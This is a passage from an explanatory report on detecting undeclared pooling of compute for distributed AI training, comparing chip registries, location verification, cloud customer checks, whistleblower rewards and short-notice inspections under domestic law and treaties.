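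A registry is most useful against developers who have chips nobody knows about. Rahman rates it highly because distributed training wastes some compute, so a secret network needs more chips than a single site would. If the registry covers most of the world's chips, it is hard to find enough unregistered ones for such a network. Officials learn much less from the registry about a pool whose members have registered every chip, because it records who owns the chips but not what they compute.

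No such registry exists, though ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a small step towards one. The American rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month. Officials can learn from these reports where chips arrived, but not who used them later.

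Under the plan in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), countries would locate and start tracking a very large share of existing chips on the day an agreement began. *The Closing Window* suggests that governments could also lower the size threshold for monitoring clusters, but this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. Many more universities and small firms would have to report their machines.

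The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) distinguishes between controlling where AI hardware goes and changing its design. Location verification is a design change. A trusted server sends a chip a question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. Slow networks make the estimate less precise, but they cannot make a distant chip seem closer.

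Checking chips' locations against the registry would show whether any had been moved. This would help detect smuggling, as well as cases where one firm legally collects other holders' chips. It would not detect two partners who train one model without moving any chips.

Offline licensing is a related design in which a chip works only while it has a valid, time-limited licence. A regulator who found a pool could refuse to renew the partners' licences, though the licensing itself would not reveal the pool. Rahman notes that neither feature exists on current hardware and that manufacturers could add them later only to chips with suitable firmware, the basic software built into a device. Older chips without such firmware would therefore remain a gap for as long as people used them.

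### Customer checks by cloud companies

When holders rent their chips, the cloud company has records of who pays and how much compute each customer uses. The American remote-access rule gives cloud companies a strong reason to keep such records, since it adds up access across "linked data centers". The Commerce Department expects only about a hundred more licence applications a year, but ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the rule at all.

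*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, describes how cloud companies might detect structuring. To find a pool, a cloud company would also have to ask each customer whether anyone else was contributing to the same model.

Even then, if the partners rented from different cloud companies, no single company could test the answers. All of the companies would have to send them to a regulator for comparison. This is better than having the companies share the answers with each other, which customers would probably object to.

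### Whistleblowers and interviews

Employees can reveal that the partners have an agreement, which no measurement of chips can show. Rahman thinks whistleblowing suits distributed training because many sites need many people to buy, install and maintain equipment, and any of them might report it. MIRI similarly imagines technicians visiting tens of thousands of small installations. A pool of registered holders would have far fewer sites, perhaps three to twenty. A technician at one of them might see only a normal, licensed training run, so the useful witnesses would be the engineers and managers who deal with the other partners.

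Those people must know that an undeclared pool is illegal, and they need protection if they report it. Rahman recommends the American system for securities fraud as a model, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them against retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports. It would not cover illegal training, and Rahman proposes a parallel scheme for that.

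Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that large majorities in the Congress elected in November 2026 might support protection for AI whistleblowers, though he is less sure of this than of support for stronger export controls. If the president vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. By Wiblin's count, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

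Partners can also report each other. Competition authorities often waive penalties for the first cartel member to confess, which gives every member a reason to confess before the others do. A regulator of pools could make the same offer. The offer would work best against pools with many partners, since each partner would have to trust all the others.

Without waiting for anyone to come forward, inspectors could interview engineers at several holders separately, ask them the same questions, and look for contradictions. Baker and colleagues warn that how well this works depends on how well people can lie, and that governments could abuse better lie-detection technology.

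### Short-notice inspections

Inspectors with reason to suspect a pool could visit a partner's site at short notice. They would look for the shared model, the software that exchanges updates and any results that came from other sites. Rahman and MIRI both expect that evidence from one site could lead inspectors to the others. Because some distributed runs continue after losing a site, Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time.

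The number of visits is partly a political choice. In 1963, according to War on the Rocks, the United States wanted seven inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union offered three. Each government based its number on how much doubt it could accept, not on a technical finding. The treaty they signed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

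Rahman cites a more recent precedent, a treaty that took effect in 2011 and let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear sites 18 times a year. Those visits stopped in 2020, during the pandemic, and never resumed. At 18 visits a year, inspectors would make about three during a 58-day run. If three of the twenty holders in the reference case pooled their compute, inspectors choosing sites at random would have about a 40% chance of visiting at least one of the three. If there were two hundred holders and three pooled, the chance would be below 5%. Random visits may deter some partners, but inspectors need logs, tips or other evidence to choose the right sites.

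### Firms under one government and states under a treaty

Rahman rates several measures separately against private developers and against states, and estimates the burden on people not doing distributed training. His ratings assume a developer who spreads unregistered chips over many small sites. The last column gives estimates of how much each measure would help against the holders in the reference case, whose chips are all registered.

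| Measure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on others | Against a pool of registered holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Low, except when chips move |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | High for firms, low for states |
| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | None, since the clusters are registered |
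| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium, if records point to the right sites |

The memory limit in the amended draft treaty helps mainly by forcing a developer with unregistered chips to use more sites, where more people could report it. The registry's rating is based on the assumption that most chips can verify their location, which requires features that manufacturers have not yet included. A paper registry, customer checks, whistleblower rewards and inspections could begin with existing hardware. Compute logs could too, although auditors would have to trust the companies' own software until better devices were available.

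A government that regulates several firms can use its ordinary legal powers to demand contracts, bank records and logs from all of them, compare the answers and punish anyone who lies. It mainly needs one office with the authority to see every holder's records, because separate auditors would each see only their own firm's lawful part of the training run. If the partners are in different countries, their governments need an agreement to exchange records for the same reason.

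Under a treaty, the holder may be a state that controls the records, the staff and access to the site. Nobody can compel it to produce a contract, and its employees may face prison if they talk. Baker and colleagues suggest that an inspecting body with unclear evidence could first ask for an explanation, then investigate, demand closer monitoring of particular sites, request a temporary halt or impose a partial penalty. They also suggest that a government should normally discover violations on its own territory before outsiders do, so failing to report one may indicate that it was involved. This inference is weaker for pools, since a government could honestly have found nothing unlawful at home.

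Countries outside the treaty are another difficulty. War on the Rocks points out that a deal between the United States and China would depend on other states that host chips, cloud services and distributed training. In the reference case, if two members declared a joint run using their full allowances, even a small contribution from a country outside the treaty would take the model over the limit, and inspectors would have no right to see that country's records.
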